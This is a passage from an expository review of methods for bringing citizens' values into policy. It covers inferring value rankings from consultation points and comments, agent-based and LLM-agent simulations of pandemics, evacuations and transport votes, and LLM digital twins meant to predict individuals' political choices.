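Finally, the program tries to break ties, but the tie for first place remains because the person mentioned both values. Two short comments have moved self-determination from last place to joint first. Comparing the reasons with one another lowers the two values the person mentioned, which may be why this step, used alone, did slightly worse than the points in later tests.

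A bigger worry is that the method treats not mentioning a value as evidence that the person doesn't connect it with the option. If a resident thinks it too obvious to mention that public money should be well spent, the program will remove cost-effectiveness from that option. The original procedure also only changes ones to zeros. If someone explains option 5 by cooperation, which has a 0 there, the program removes the higher-ranked values but doesn't add cooperation. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a version that fills in the missing 1, which seems clearly better. Neither version can adjust the matrix for the 500 people who wrote no reasons, since the program has only their points and the starting matrix used for everyone.

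### Checking the estimates against human readers

To test the method, Siebert and colleagues asked two evaluators, who knew the consultation but not how the program worked, to read participants' points and reasons. The evaluators judged which of two values a participant ranked higher, or whether the two were tied. Of their 1,047 judgements, 766 were definite answers and the rest were "I do not know".

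The two evaluators judged the same pair for the same participant 269 times and agreed 122 times, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as often as the points alone did, according to the 2024 paper. The 2022 paper reported 3.31 times.

There are several reasons to discount this improvement. The points-only baseline was weak because it put cost-effectiveness first for everybody. The evaluators had read the written reasons, so they would naturally favor a method that uses them. Counting the values mentioned in the reasons and ignoring the points did nearly as well as the full method. Two informed readers with all the evidence disagreed about most pairs, and nobody asked the participants, who could have settled the matter.

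Liscio and colleagues then replaced the human annotators with a Dutch language model, since no municipality will pay people to label every comment. The model's labels had an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would mean that it found every value and added no wrong ones. These errors had a limited effect on the rankings of the five values. The difference between two rankings was measured on a scale where reversing one pair adds 2 and reversing all ten pairs gives 20. Using the model's labels instead of the annotators' moved a participant's ranking by 1.88 on average. For the same person, the ranking from points alone and the ranking from reasons alone were 8.0 apart, partly because people who wrote little left many values tied. The choice between trusting points and trusting reasons therefore affects a ranking much more than labelling errors do.

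### Learning values from behaviour

Asking people for points and comments takes effort from them and the organisers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead try to learn value systems from what people do, in two stages.

The program first learns what each value means in a given setting. Its input is a set of pairs of behaviours, such as two routes through a city, each with a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better one serves the value than the other. A neural network then looks for a scoring function A that reproduces those numbers:

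y = exp A(a) / (exp A(a) + exp A(b))

If two routes serve the value equally well, y = 0.5, and y approaches 1 as route a's advantage over the other route grows. The program needs these comparisons because people's favourite options don't show how they would rank the rest.

The second stage uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds the goals that would make observed behaviour the best choice. Here the program observes one agent and searches for the value weights that would make that agent's actions optimal. The output is one scoring function per value, shared by all agents, and a separate set of weights for each agent.

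The Frisian method instead gives each resident their own matrix. A system with a single shared scoring function cannot represent the two kinds of mourner. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this and say their assumption of a common meaning may fail in multicultural societies. They find the assumption more plausible in fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what doing good or respecting autonomy involves.

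The program was tested only on simulated agents. In the first test, firefighters in a burning tower weighed professionalism, meaning good practice and reasonable caution, against saving lives at any risk. The program recovered the weights they gave these values to within 0.002. In the second test, drivers on 714 road segments modelled on Shanghai weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Given two random courses of action, the program predicted which one an agent would prefer more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and at least 95% of the time for the drivers.

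No result from Súdwest-Fryslân comes close to these figures, but the simulations were a much easier test. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted scores, exactly as the program assumes, whereas residents may not. The researchers also gave the program each agent's complete decision rule when estimating the weights, which no one could do for a real person.

### Finding groups that share a value system

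Hofweber and colleagues want one agent for each stakeholder group, which requires a way to define the groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group agents by their values. Their program repeatedly shows simulated agents two behaviours and asks which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. It sorts the agents into clusters and learns one set of value weights per cluster, along with a course of action that suits those weights.

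In a driving simulation, 28 agents held 14 value systems, and the program grouped them into four to six clusters. A cluster's weights agreed with its members' preferences in about 91% of comparisons. In a firefighting simulation with five value systems, the figure was about 97%. Fewer clusters are easier for an official to understand, but even in these simple simulations, an agent representing a cluster would sometimes misreport its members' preferences. The method also requires asking many questions, and the researchers want to reduce the number before applying it to people.

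An earlier version for one-off choices, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), used real travel data. The groups it found reflected the purpose of people's trips, such as shopping or business, as well as their stated preferences. The same person could therefore appear to hold one value system on a business trip and another on a shopping trip. The paper leaves separating people's goals from their values to future work.

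### Choices that fit more than one set of values

People can make the same choice for different reasons, like the two neighbours who ranked the 20 ppb arsenic limit first. Liscio and colleagues also cite Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. A homeowner without solar panels might not care about the climate, or might care but keep putting off arranging the installation.

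This can mislead a program even when it has perfect data, as it did with one simulated driver. The driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program inferred 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency, and these weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly. Faster roads on this network also burn less fuel, so a small weight on sustainability fit the driver's choices just as well as none.

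The error hardly matters for predicting routes on the same roads, but it would matter for policy, because new policies often separate outcomes that used to occur together. If the city proposed lower speed limits to save fuel, the inferred weights would predict some support from a driver who doesn't support the change at all.

Written reasons narrow the possibilities, and Siebert and colleagues propose to narrow them further by having the program ask participants whether its guess is right: "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" In principle, this answers the objection well, since the person knows things that no record of choices contains. It also lets people notice when their points and their reasons don't match, and change one or the other.

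The only evidence so far on asking people comes from a simulation. Liscio and colleagues reasoned that a program should first approach the people whose points conflict most with their reasons. In each round, the program picked 39 participants and looked up annotators' labels for their comments instead of getting answers from them. This worked no better than picking people at random, because the program tended to choose people who had written very little and so learned little from each of them. The result is evidence against this way of choosing whom to ask, but it doesn't show that asking people is unhelpful.

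Real participants might also agree with a guess just because a computer made it, or give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Liscio and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral choices come more from intuition than from reasoning. They reply that they are modelling deliberation to support public participation, not to explain how individuals make moral decisions. This position is reasonable for a consultation, because an official has to justify a policy with reasons that residents will stand behind, whatever first led those residents to their choices.

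A consultation may also not need to choose whom to ask. Five values make only ten pairs, so every participant could see their inferred ranking and correct it immediately, which Liscio and colleagues suggest as a next step. The annotators' full list of 18 values would make 153 pairs, so the program would have to select which pairs to ask about.

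## Simulating what a policy would do, with the people it affects

Even a resident who puts safety first needs some idea of how each arsenic limit would affect her water and her bill before she can choose between them. Some of these effects can be calculated directly, but others depend on how people react to the policy. Modellers use agent-based models to simulate those reactions.

### How an agent-based model works

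Suppose a town of 100 households needs a treatment plant that costs $30,000 a year (all figures in this example are invented). An equal split is $300 per household, but a household can instead disconnect and drink untreated water from its own well. In the model, each household is an agent whose only rule is to disconnect if the yearly bill exceeds its limit. The limit is $290 for ten households, $320 for fifteen, and $450 for the other 75.

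In the first step the bill is $300, so ten households leave. Splitting the cost among the remaining 90 raises the bill to $333, and fifteen more leave. The bill then rises to $400, which the last 75 accept. The policy was meant to make water safer, but it has led a quarter of the town's households to drink untreated water.

The plant, the wells and the billing system form the agents' environment. The modeller measures the final bill and the number of households on untreated water. To compare policies, the modeller changes one thing and runs the steps again. With a grant of $1,500 a year, the first bill is $285 and nobody leaves. The modeller could not have seen from the average cost per household that $15 each makes so much difference. Most real models also include chance events, so modellers run each policy many times. Some advisory systems, such as KITA AI, offer an optional simulator.

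### Calibration and validation

The result depends heavily on the households' limits. If the ten most reluctant households would pay $310 instead of $290, nobody leaves even without the grant. *Calibration* means adjusting such numbers until the model reproduces existing observations. *Validation* means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose, preferably against observations not used in calibration.

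*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) shows both in a model of bus and car travel. The model is calibrated to the first four rows of this table but not the fifth, which compares speeds in traffic with speeds on an empty road.

| | Chicago, data | Chicago, model | Houston, data | Houston, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of travel by public transport | 30% | 29% | 4% | 4% |
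| Daily riders (millions) | 1.47 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Share of operating budget from fares | 43% | 44% | 12% | 11% |
| Peak-hour budget per km² | $441 | $441 | $125 | $125 |
| Congestion index | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The match on congestion is some evidence that the model describes today's traffic. It's much weaker evidence about the effects of a new $1 charge on drivers, because the modelled version of current Chicago policy has no driver charge. Transport forecasts also have a poor record. Yan and colleagues cite a finding that demand forecasts for about 85% of rail projects were off by more than 20%.

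Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that nobody ever observes what would have happened under the policies an official rejected, a limit that better data can't remove. Responding to a similar doubt, Dignum (2023), in *Should we make predictions based on social simulations?*, argues that a model of behaviour has to be valid only in the aspects essential to the question. That seems right, but modellers often learn that an aspect is essential only after leaving it out.

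### Companion modelling

People who live with a problem may notice such an omission sooner than a modeller. In *companion modelling*, which French researchers developed in the 1990s for shared land and water, stakeholders help decide what goes into the model and then play it as a role-playing game, making the choices that software agents would otherwise make. A farmer with no knowledge of programming can object that nobody would plant rice that late. The researchers correct the rules, program them, run scenarios that would take too long to play by hand, and bring the results back for discussion.

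Gurung, Bousquet and Trébuil used this method in Bhutan's Lingmuteychu watershed, where farmers in an upstream and a downstream village were in conflict over irrigation water (*Companion Modeling, Conflict Resolution, and Institution Building*, 2006). The farmers checked the game's landscape and rules of behaviour by playing it, and the researchers then turned it into a computer model to explore other ways of sharing the water. The villages reached an agreement on the water. The researchers then built a second model to help people set up an institution for managing the whole watershed.

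This was a real decision, and few simulations in this field have contributed to one. The decision doesn't show that the model predicted water use well, since the game may have helped mainly by getting the two villages to talk.

### ASSOCC, a pandemic simulation with needs and values

In March 2020, with no time for role-playing games, Frank Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, e-mailed colleagues and doctoral students asking for help simulating the COVID-19 crisis. Fourteen people built the simulation, ASSOCC, without funding. In *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic*, Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual epidemic models were not enough because they put people into groups such as "susceptible" and "infected" and treat everyone in a group alike. A modeller represents a school closure by lowering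 the rate of contact. But if the children go to their grandparents instead, they may have more contact with the people the virus harms most.

ASSOCC's agents live in households and move between homes, schools, shops, workplaces and hospitals, with four steps to a day. Their five needs are safety, belonging, self-esteem, autonomy and survival, which the team derived from psychological theories of motives and Schwartz's general list of values. Each need drains over time like a leaking tank and refills when the agent does something that serves it. At each step, the agent looks for an activity that serves an important need that is running low.

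Most needs have several parts. Safety, for example, includes having food, having money, avoiding infection and complying with the rules. An agent's food supply counts as full when it has two weeks of essentials at home, and the agent can restock only by shopping, which carries some risk of infection. The calculation uses the lower of the food and money scores, so having plenty of money can't make up for a lack of food. An agent's options also depend on its context. A shop worker who fears infection normally goes to work anyway, while an office worker with the same fear can stay at home. Lockdown reduces an agent's autonomy, and if autonomy falls far enough, the agent may break the rules, although its need to comply makes this less likely.

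### Closing the schools

In one experiment, Dignum and colleagues closed the schools as soon as one of about 330 agents was infected, and an adult in each affected household stayed home to work and look after the children. They compared this with adults working from home while the schools stayed open. They based the results on 40 runs.

Neither closing schools nor having adults work from home lowered the peak of the simulated epidemic. With schools closed, about 210 agents were infected at the peak and 80 died. With adults working from home, the figures were about 215 and 78. This was because the agents had a need for belonging, so after a week at home they went out to the shops at the weekend, where they mixed with people they wouldn't have met at work or school. A model that represents a closure only as a drop in contacts would not show this effect.

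The numbers deserve much less confidence than the mechanism. Dignum and colleagues call the differences not significant, yet write that closing schools increases the spread. About a quarter of the simulated population died, many times the death rate of the real disease. The epidemic also peaked after about ten days, which left a school closure very little time to work. The researchers say the tool is for exploring consequences and avoids detailed predictions, but an unrealistically fast epidemic can also distort a comparison between policies.

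The same model could track money as well as infections. When the simulated government paid the wages of people whose shops had closed, total capital rose slightly because people had little to spend it on, but the government's reserves fell quickly. An official could see the conflict between protecting incomes and public finances without the program ranking one above the other.

### Two models of a tracing app

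ASSOCC attracted most attention for finding that phone apps that warn people who have been near someone infected did little to reduce infections. A chapter by Lorig, Jensen and colleagues in Dignum, *Social Simulation for a Crisis* (2021), compares ASSOCC with a model by epidemiologists at Oxford. In the Oxford model, an app used by 56% of people cut the share of the population ever infected from about 62% to 23%. In ASSOCC, about 75% caught the virus without an app, and an app with nearly the same uptake reduced that only slightly.

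ASSOCC's app was better than the Oxford model's because it recorded every contact rather than 80% of them. The models' results differed because of other assumptions. ASSOCC's agents averaged 60 contacts a day because the model counted everyone in the same place. The Oxford figure was about ten plus the household, based on a survey of whom people remembered meeting. Oxford's agents broke quarantine at a fixed rate of 2% a day, while ASSOCC's broke it mostly at weekends, when they missed company. The Oxford model also kept older people at home after the lockdown ended.

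Some of these differences reflect real insight into behaviour. For example, it's easy to catch a virus on a bus from someone you don't remember. But the ASSOCC team also made the virus more contagious so that it wouldn't die out among only about 1,100 agents. That setting isn't based on how people behave, and it probably made the app look less effective.

Lorig and colleagues compared the two models because data on the real effects of such measures were scarce. They judged the graphs by their shape and trend. Such a comparison can reveal hidden assumptions, but it can't establish which model is right. Dignum writes that later events confirmed ASSOCC's result. A Umeå University press article, Skeidsvoll (2021), *New simulation tool for covid-19 beats epidemiological models*, goes further, quoting Dignum as saying that the tool had been more accurate than other models every time. Neither the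 school experiment nor the comparison with the Oxford model supports so broad a claim.

### What officials did with ASSOCC

Officials made little direct use of it. According to Dignum, the people advising governments turned down the team's offers to extend their existing models or supply better estimates for them. The team reached the public debate through journalists and individual politicians, who were most interested in results that contradicted the government. When people asked why its tracing-app result differed from the official models, the team took months to work out an answer, and by then governments had made their decisions.

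Dignum accepts that a crisis is a bad time to try out an unfamiliar tool, and wants a permanent place for social simulation in the institutes that advise governments. He knows of one agent-based model of the pandemic that was used to advise government in Australia on school closures, air travel and social distancing. *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a review of 126 articles, found a mismatch between policy makers' needs and the models available.

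### Welfare services in nine countries

The AI FORA project used agent-based models to study how governments should provide welfare and whether AI should help. Petra Ahrweiler and Nigel Gilbert edited a volume of these models. According to The Living Library, a website on innovation in governance, the volume draws on case studies from nine countries with different values. The models are used to examine how each country provides welfare services and what would happen if AI supported or replaced current practice. The contributors want the people affected to help design both the AI and the policies around it, because social norms differ and a system that suits one country's idea of who should get help may not suit another's.

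### Evacuating a graduation ceremony

In a model like ASSOCC, programmers have to write the agents' rules in advance. An LLM agent can read an announcement and respond to it in words, which is useful for simulating emergencies, when people may misunderstand instructions or go looking for their families. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a 16-month project to develop such a simulation with an American university's emergency team. The researchers worked mainly with five officials, including directors responsible for disaster recovery and social media.

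The first version had 100 agents exchanging messages about a campus lockdown. The officials worried about misinformation, but they saw little use for the simulation because nobody could check it against the real conversation, much of which would take place in private channels. The officials and researchers chose to simulate the yearly graduation ceremony instead, which the researchers could watch.

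The next version had 500 agents leaving a simplified stadium, and the officials immediately saw problems. It had no aisles, bottlenecks or volunteers, and every agent moved at the same speed, although some guests would need a ramp. One official pointed out that each graduate would probably have at least two relatives there. Nobody had mentioned families when they discussed earlier what the simulation needed. Li and colleagues call this the "fix-it" response, in which people who can't list everything that matters can often recognise what is missing.

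A version with 3,000 agents added the aisles, the volunteers and slow-moving guests. The officials found it credible and used recordings of it to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony. The researchers then watched the real crowd and found that more than half were family or friends, whom the training version had left out. The worst congestion formed near the family seats as graduates went to find their relatives and friends.

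The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, including the families. GPT-4.1 decided where each agent wanted to go and what it wrote to its group, and ordinary code moved it through the stadium. One official said the simulated time for a routine exit matched the usual 20 minutes. The team then tested changes for severe weather and a bomb threat. Moving the volunteers made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner reduced by 23% the time it took for 80% of agents to get out. An official suggested a different exit behind the stage, but it did worse in the simulation and the team dropped it.

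The northwest exit went to a feasibility review. The officials adopted two other changes: training volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and writing separate procedures for different emergencies. Li and colleagues conclude that a simulation is most useful when it starts from a recurring, observable event and concerns decisions the officials have the power to make. They expect long-term climate adaptation or national security to be harder.

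The researchers also describe how trust in the routine exit carried over to the bomb threat, and they recommend building trust this way. This is the weakest step in the method, because frightened people may not behave like people strolling out after a ceremony, and the researchers never observed an emergency. They acknowledge this, and also that they didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

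A follow-up, *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), let five preparedness professionals change a simulation of 12,278 agents while it ran. They could move exits, add threats or reword an announcement, then look up an agent's stated reason for going where it did. The professionals found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't noticed. The agents' stated reasons can be misleading, though, like other explanations from LLMs.

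### A simulated vote on bus fares

Yan and colleagues used LLM agents for a question on which people's interests conflict more openly. They assigned one agent to each of Chicago's 77 community areas and had the agents vote on 27 transport policies. Each policy combined a bus fare ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75), a sales tax rate (0.5%, 1% or 1.5%) and a charge per car trip (nothing, $0.50 or $1). A calibrated travel model supplied each policy's travel times and costs. Yan and colleagues withheld the model's estimates of total welfare and inequality from the agents and used them to judge the outcome.

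The GPT-4o agents chose a $0.75 fare, a 1% tax and a $0.50 car charge under each of three voting methods. The travel model's best policy for total welfare had the same fare and car charge but a 1.5% tax. Its best policy for the worst-off traveller also raised the car charge to $1. The agents' choice was therefore close to the model's recommendations, except that it had a lower tax.

GPT-4o chose that winner in all ten rounds of ranked voting, but this is weak evidence of how firmly Chicago would support it, because the researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. When they switched to Claude 3.5, a policy with a 0.5% tax won six rounds and GPT-4o's choice won four. An official who consulted only one of these models could have mistaken a result specific to that model for the city's opinion.

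The setup may also explain some of the dislike of taxes. Two of the three things agents were told to consider were the income left after taxes, fares and fees, and the money left for non-essentials. None of the three was fairness to other communities.

GPT-4o's Chicago results also raise doubts about giving each community its own agent, because doing so didn't change how many rounds each policy won. When Yan and colleagues gave the 77 agents local data on income and travel, the original winner won eight rounds and a version with a $1 car charge won two. The the split was the same when each agent represented an average Chicago resident. The community agents did vary more in their votes, and those for poorer areas tended to oppose higher taxes, as one would expect. In Houston, where few people use public transport, GPT-4o's agents chose the lowest tax and the highest car charge in all ten rounds.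 Yan and colleagues suggest this may reflect sensitivity to local politics, but they didn't compare any of the votes with real residents' views.

Other researchers start from surveys of real people. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) describes 514 agents, each with 57 attributes from a respondent's answers, that repeatedly report how far they would support a party with certain transport policies. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) uses personas drawn from research on Dutch social-housing tenants, and recommends checking the spread of answers as well as the average. If half the tenants strongly favour a renovation and half strongly oppose it, a simulation in which everyone is neutral would match the average but miss the disagreement. Even a correct spread would not show whether an agent can predict what a particular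 person would choose.

### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo and colleagues think simulations should meet three preconditions before they inform important decisions. The researchers worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation of how immigrants respond to support services could help one government improve those services and another plan deportations, and greater accuracy would make the second use more harmful.

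Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that officials must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Past discrimination shapes the records that modellers use for calibration, so a model that fits those records closely can reproduce the discrimination. They want developers to collect calibration data with the community, check the results against what its members report, and state which differences between people the model can't capture. Developers who don't do this should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.

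The second is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Asking them to comment on a finished simulation doesn't count as participation. They should also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to dispute them.

The third is accountability. The public record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions it shouldn't control the validation, and people harmed by its use need a way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish a report on each simulation and keep the report up to date as officials use the simulation.

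Even the graduation project, the most careful of the LLM simulations here, would not pass this test. The officials who run the evacuations took part, but the students and relatives who would have to get out had no comparable role. The researchers and officials also validated the simulation themselves. This may be acceptable for a stadium evacuation, but it would not be for a policy on immigration or welfare.

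A gap between a model's results and a community's own reports should prompt an investigation into both. Luo and colleagues go too far in requiring modellers to treat any such gap as a failure of the model, because people can be wrong about what they will do and about what will happen when everyone does it. In the invented town, each household could report its limit accurately and still be surprised that a quarter of them ended up on untreated water. Leaving a group out is also a problem, since the simulation will then show officials only how a policy affects everyone else.

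### Whether taking part improves the model

The graduation project is good evidence that participation makes a model more acceptable to those who take part. Officials who had dismissed the first version changed their procedures because of the last one. ASSOCC's team worked without the officials it hoped to advise and had no direct influence on them, although the crisis and the team's lack of standing would have made influence difficult anyway. The agreement in Bhutan also suggests that participation increases acceptance.

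Participation also made the graduation model more complete. The officials' input added ramps, volunteers and families to it, and without families the model couldn't have reproduced the congestion around the family seats. These corrections improved its accuracy, though nobody measured how much each one reduced the error.

But the officials already trusted the 3,000-agent version enough to train volunteers with it when it lacked more than half of the crowd, and only observing the real event showed how much that mattered. People who help build a model may also share its blind spots, or judge it leniently because it is partly theirs. A fair test would be to save the version from before the stakeholders' corrections, have both versions predict the next ceremony, and let someone outside the project compare the predictions with what the crowd does.

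## Predicting what a person would choose

In the simulated vote on Chicago's bus fares, nobody checked whether residents would have voted as their agents did. When an agent represents one real person, researchers can easily check by asking both the same question and comparing the answers. They have now done this with a few thousand people. The agents predict fairly well how a type of person would answer, but they are much worse at predicting how two people of the same type would differ.

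### From voting software to augmented democracy

Programs that help citizens take part in politics are older than language models. In *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005) proposed using mobile agents, programs that can move between computers, for activities such as attending a convention or voting for a candidate. They wanted to make such applications easier to write.

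In 2018 César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed a more ambitious agent. *Augmented Democracy* describes his plan to give each citizen a *digital twin*, a program that predicts how that citizen would vote on every bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires, reading or shopping habits, and the citizen's corrections. *Augmented democracy* is the use of such twins to let people take part directly in many more decisions than they have time for.

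The main argument for the plan is that people lack the time to take part in decisions. Madrid lets residents propose and vote on public spending worth tens of millions of euros, yet only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo also points out that if every twin copied the votes of its district's representative, the result would be today's democracy. The designers could then gradually give the twins more independence. Hidalgo thought the technology of the time was not ready to build competent twins.

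### The Brazilian study

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested part of the idea on 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed visitors two of 67 policies at a time and asked which they preferred. According to the paper, the policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. But the study also appears in a doctoral thesis, Gudiño-Rosero (2026), *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, whose appendix attributes some of the policies to a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.

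The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the participants, describing each person by age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models also changed their answer when the two policies swapped places, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

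The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose policies from Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's policies, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right on 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction. All three failures came when left-wing participants chose one of Bolsonaro's policies, which is where a prediction that doesn't depend on party would be most useful.

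Two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees who live in Rio de Janeiro would get identical predictions, however much they disagreed. So the test measured how well such traits predict a person's choices.

The second result is that the models' predictions helped estimate the whole group's choices from a small sample. A policy's *win rate* is the share of its pairings that it won, so a policy chosen in 12 of 20 pairings has a win rate of 60%. The researchers took the choices of a small random sample, added the models' predictions for some of the people left out, and checked how closely the resulting win rates matched those of all 267 participants. They measured the match by R², which is 100% when one set of win rates perfectly predicts the other. Adding the predictions raised R² from roughly 30% to 75% with a sample of 5%, or about 13 people, but by only 7 to 10 points with a sample of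 25%. Taking the majority prediction of several models did no better than using a single model, as one would expect if their errors overlap.

"Everyone" here means 267 volunteers, more of them liberal than conservative. The study gives no estimate of what Brazilians want.

### Richer data and newer models

The models of 2024 were small by current standards and were given only five facts about each person. Later researchers gave stronger models far more information, but the largest public test of this approach had disappointing results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions.

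They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its human's. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
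| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between 14 facts and 500 answers is not statistically significant, but the correlation did improve. The paper gives an example of how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate something 2 and 4. Twins built on demographics might answer 3 and 3, and twins built on all the data might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the second pair are in the right order. An official who wants to know which residents will object most could use that ordering, though a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

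The average across twins also typically missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because the twins tend to be wrong in the same direction. This fits the Brazilian result, in which predictions helped a lot when the researchers had asked 13 people but only a little when they had asked 67.

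Newer models made little difference. Peng and colleagues ran their main test on GPT-4.1 and repeated it with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation with any set-up was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Models released since may do better. The correlations were lower on political questions than on others, which is more worrying for public policy.

Other researchers report higher figures. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* describes an earlier test of the same 500-question twins. A 2026 paper's summary of that test puts the twins at about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers later. But the test did not compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone, so it could not show what the 500 answers had added. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives the same warning about personality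 tests, where models often had low errors even though they stayed close to the population average. Similarly, if 80% of a town supports a bypass, an agent that predicts support from every resident is right 80% of the time without learning anything about individual residents.

The kind of information a twin has about a person may matter more than the amount. In the Brazilian study, the gains were larger when the models also had some of the person's own choices among the 67 policies. Those choices are more closely related to a view about, say, hiring software than a personality test is. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) supports this reading. Its program uses the new question to search the person's past answers for relevant evidence. On a set of pricing questions, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano from 0.573 to 0.623 in one round of answers and from 0.558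 to 0.626 in another.

### Judging an agent by the group's decision

All these scores compare an agent's answers with a person's. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches an outcome as good for its members as the one it would have reached with that person present. They think comparing answers is the wrong test. Copying every answer is too strong a requirement because many differences, such as wording, don't affect the decision, but it is also too weak because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

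Suppose a committee of five residents decides by majority, and one of them, Rosa, sends an agent. Here are two agents she might send:

| Proposal | Other four | Rosa | Agent A | Agent B | Result with Rosa | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 3 for, 1 against | For | Against | For | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Car park | 4 against | For | Against | For | Fails | Fails | Fails |
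| Playground | 2 for, 2 against | For | For | Against | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Agent A gets two of Rosa's three votes wrong, but neither error changes the outcome. Agent B gets only one wrong, but she loses the playground as a result. Agent B is better by the usual measure but worse by Jarrett and colleagues' standard.

If the committee needs four votes out of five to pass anything, the verdict is reversed. The bus lane now passes with Rosa and fails with A, while B matches her result on all three proposals. For this reason the formal version of the standard looks at the worst case over a whole set of decision procedures:

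discrepancy = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)] )

Here τ is the procedure, ω is the outcome with the real people, and ω′ is the outcome with agents in their place. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance events, and L measures how far apart the two sets of values are. A perfect representative has a discrepancy of zero.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on discussions among 2,290 people in Britain, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in people's place. One participant had warned that too severe a tax would drive the wealthy abroad, and the larger trained model wrote that the tax should not be "so severe as to make people leave the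 country". When trained models replaced one member's criticism, or everyone's, the final statement was worth about as much to the group as before, while untrained models made it clearly worse.

The agents' task was easier than that of Hidalgo's twins, because their input included the person's own opinion on the same question. Another AI model, not the participants, estimated how much each person would agree with the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest, so replacing a single criticism had little effect, whoever wrote it.

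That last observation points to a weakness in the standard. Rosa was the only one who wanted the car park, so an agent could misreport her view on it every time and still count as faithful. Even an agent that answered at random would count as faithful to a resident who is always outvoted. An official who needs to know who objected, and why, also has to check individual answers.

Online platforms such as Polis ask people to vote on one another's comments. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that nobody can read thousands of comments, so a common solution is to infer the missing votes statistically. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) proposes judging the inferred votes by whether they preserve the overall picture of agreement, conflict and minority support. Its data cover more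 than 90,000 people and a million votes, or about eleven votes each, so the inferred votes can easily outnumber the real ones.

### Agents for Swiss parties

Gudiño-Rosero extends the approach from citizens to political parties. A party's official statement gives one position, but its members of parliament often hold several. The thesis uses a separate agent to represent each of 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, and each agent receives that lawmaker's record from 2003 to 2023. A program first sorts the speeches, votes and papers into a *knowledge graph*, a network that links each document to the policies in it, the lawmaker's vote and the people those policies affect.

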